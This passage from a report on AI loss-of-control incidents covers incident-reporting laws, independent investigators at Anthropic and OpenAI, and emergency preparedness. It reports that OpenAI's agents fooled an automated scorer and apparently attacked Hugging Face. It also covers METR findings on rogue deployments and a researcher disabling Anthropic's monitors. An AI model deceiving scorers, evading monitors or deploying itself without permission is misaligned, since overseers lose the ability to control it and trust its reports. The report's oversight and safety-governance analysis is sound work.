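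Slow change is a more basic problem for the scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect models to gain influence gradually over social and economic decisions, yet most levels on their scale depend on incidents. The licensing agency's drift would produce no incidents to count, since each refusal has a respectable reason and nobody reports a failure. The closest indicator, model and behaviour drift, describes a change in the model, but people can become more dependent on a model that doesn't change. If a whole economy came to depend on AI in this way, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the warning level could stay at 0 while people lost the ability to change course.

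A separate scale could measure that ability. The agency could track what share of drafts its officials change, how many staff can still assess an application unaided, how long it would need to replace the system, and whether the managers' last correction worked. Suppose officials once changed 10% of drafts and could have returned to manual work in a week. If they now change 2% and would need a year, the agency has lost a good deal of control, whether or not the system sought it. For the cloud customers, the scale could track how long they would need to move back. The scale would be a poor guide to intent. People also depend on electricity, so treating dependence as evidence of power-seeking would cause false alarms.

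### When a company has to report

Governments can make companies share what they would rather keep private. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require the developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as California |
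| Link to AI | The model led to the harm directly or indirectly, though a reasonable likelihood is enough | The model caused or contributed to the harm, except in cases of deception | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | In force for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

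The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but it has moved to postpone most of its high-risk rules until December 2027. A draft of the code for general-purpose models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, calls for companies to provide the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". In 2025 the EU had not yet explained how to carry one out.

California's law sets a high threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists theft or alteration of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. Catastrophic harm, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident", so a gradual change would not qualify, however large. The remaining category, summarised in *What SB 53, California’s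 new AI law, does*, covers deceptive behaviour that increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured because of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so only the deception category might have applied in California. Lawyers could argue over whether fooling an automated scorer counts as subverting the developer's controls, and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe. California later acted under older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November for unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on the suit, which OpenAI says singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

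All three laws depend on the developer's judgement. OpenAI's staff misjudged two warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that mistakes an AI agent's actions for an ordinary fault will not know that it has anything to report. The EU's "reasonable likelihood" standard helps with uncertain cases, but someone still has to suspect the model.

Aviation avoids much of this problem because airlines must report accidents whatever the cause. Governments could likewise require a report when an observable event occurs, such as a large outage on a system that AI agents can alter, or the appearance of an account that nobody authorised. This would catch more disguised cases, but it would also produce thousands of reports of typing errors, so the first report would need to be short. California already requires companies to send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from their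 internal use of models, even if no harmful incident has occurred, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law also lets members of the public report an incident, so a victim need not wait for the developer to recognise that its agents were involved.

### Investigators who are free to publish

A company's report on its own incident may be correct, but the company has a stake in the conclusion. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (METR, 28 July 2026) proposes that outsiders lead the investigation of the most serious cases, or at least review it in depth.

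According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they did a narrower one.

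METR's earlier work gives a reason to start promptly. In early 2026 it concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. But it found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, so detection at the time depended less on investigators' skill than on whether somebody opened an investigation. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

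Outsiders can also test AI developers' monitoring tools. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to evade its monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find evasion very difficult because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, revealed several new weaknesses.

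Before outsiders could work inside the companies, both sides had to agree on who would control the findings. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. They worried that assessors might take trade secrets to rivals. But a detail of how a company trains its model can be both a valuable secret and the reason the model misbehaved. Anthropic said Reuters' account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

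Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other assessors have weaker terms. SecureBio, for example, which reviews biological and chemical risks, does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

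OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

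Apollo's terms are the most detailed that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

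Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

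The limit on access to staff chat could matter a great deal. Messages from 27 June, for example, might show why nobody stopped OpenAI's agents that day. Without those messages or unrestricted interviews, an assessor could explain the agents' behaviour well and still miss why people misread it.

Redactions do less harm if readers know whether the missing material matters. METR opens its reports with a statement on this. In its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, reposted in August, METR (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than guessing what is missing.

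Independent investigators can reduce both errors, since they have less reason than the company to blame a harmless fault and less reason than a rival to blame the AI. They can still fail, because the companies chose the assessors, agreed to the terms and keep the records the assessors depend on. The assessors also investigate only where a company has invited them. Nobody has a similar agreement with the hypothetical parts supplier or licensing agency, where the AI system's influence would be growing.

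### Preparing before the cause is known

Officials and engineers often have to act before an investigation is finished. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection, that developers write and practise procedures for escalating warnings, and that governments protect employees who report problems. It also recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system, because containment may fail once the system controls significant resources.

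Many of these steps make sense whatever the cause. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing the exact nature or timing of the threat. Players in RAND's tabletop exercise also looked for measures of this kind. Officials in the European exercises wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. Shamir and colleagues report that these officials also wanted channels and institutions for coordinating the government's response.

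How certain people need to be before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping an agent that is seeking power would prevent £5 million of damage. If suspending its passwords for an hour costs £1,000 and is enough to stop it, doing so is worthwhile once the probability of power-seeking exceeds 0.02%. Pausing all the company's agents for a day costs £20,000 and needs a probability above 0.4%. Withdrawing and retraining the model costs £2 million and needs a probability above 40%. An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 would therefore justify a pause but not retraining.

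The evidence must survive such a pause. Engineers under pressure to restore a service may wipe a server or install a clean copy, removing traces that could show who changed it. Companies could set their systems to copy the logs to separate storage automatically when an outage begins. They could also have someone outside the repair team check which agents had access, before those agents start again. This would have been useful at OpenAI between 5 and 7 July, when staff rebuilt the damaged service and resumed the tests without changing the agents.

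Some situations leave no time for reliable detection. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the costly cases, people can still contain the system and neutralise the threat. In the impossible ones, he argues, people have to act earlier, by restricting what an AI system could attack. Those restrictions would also protect against human hackers, so the case for them doesn't depend on settling how likely an AI attack is.

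*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become persistent rather than rare. For the cloud customers, resilience might mean keeping a working copy of their data with a second provider. The licensing agency could switch off its AI system for one week a year and have officials decide every application themselves. This would cost money and lengthen the queue, but officials would stay in practice and managers would learn whether the agency could still do without the system.
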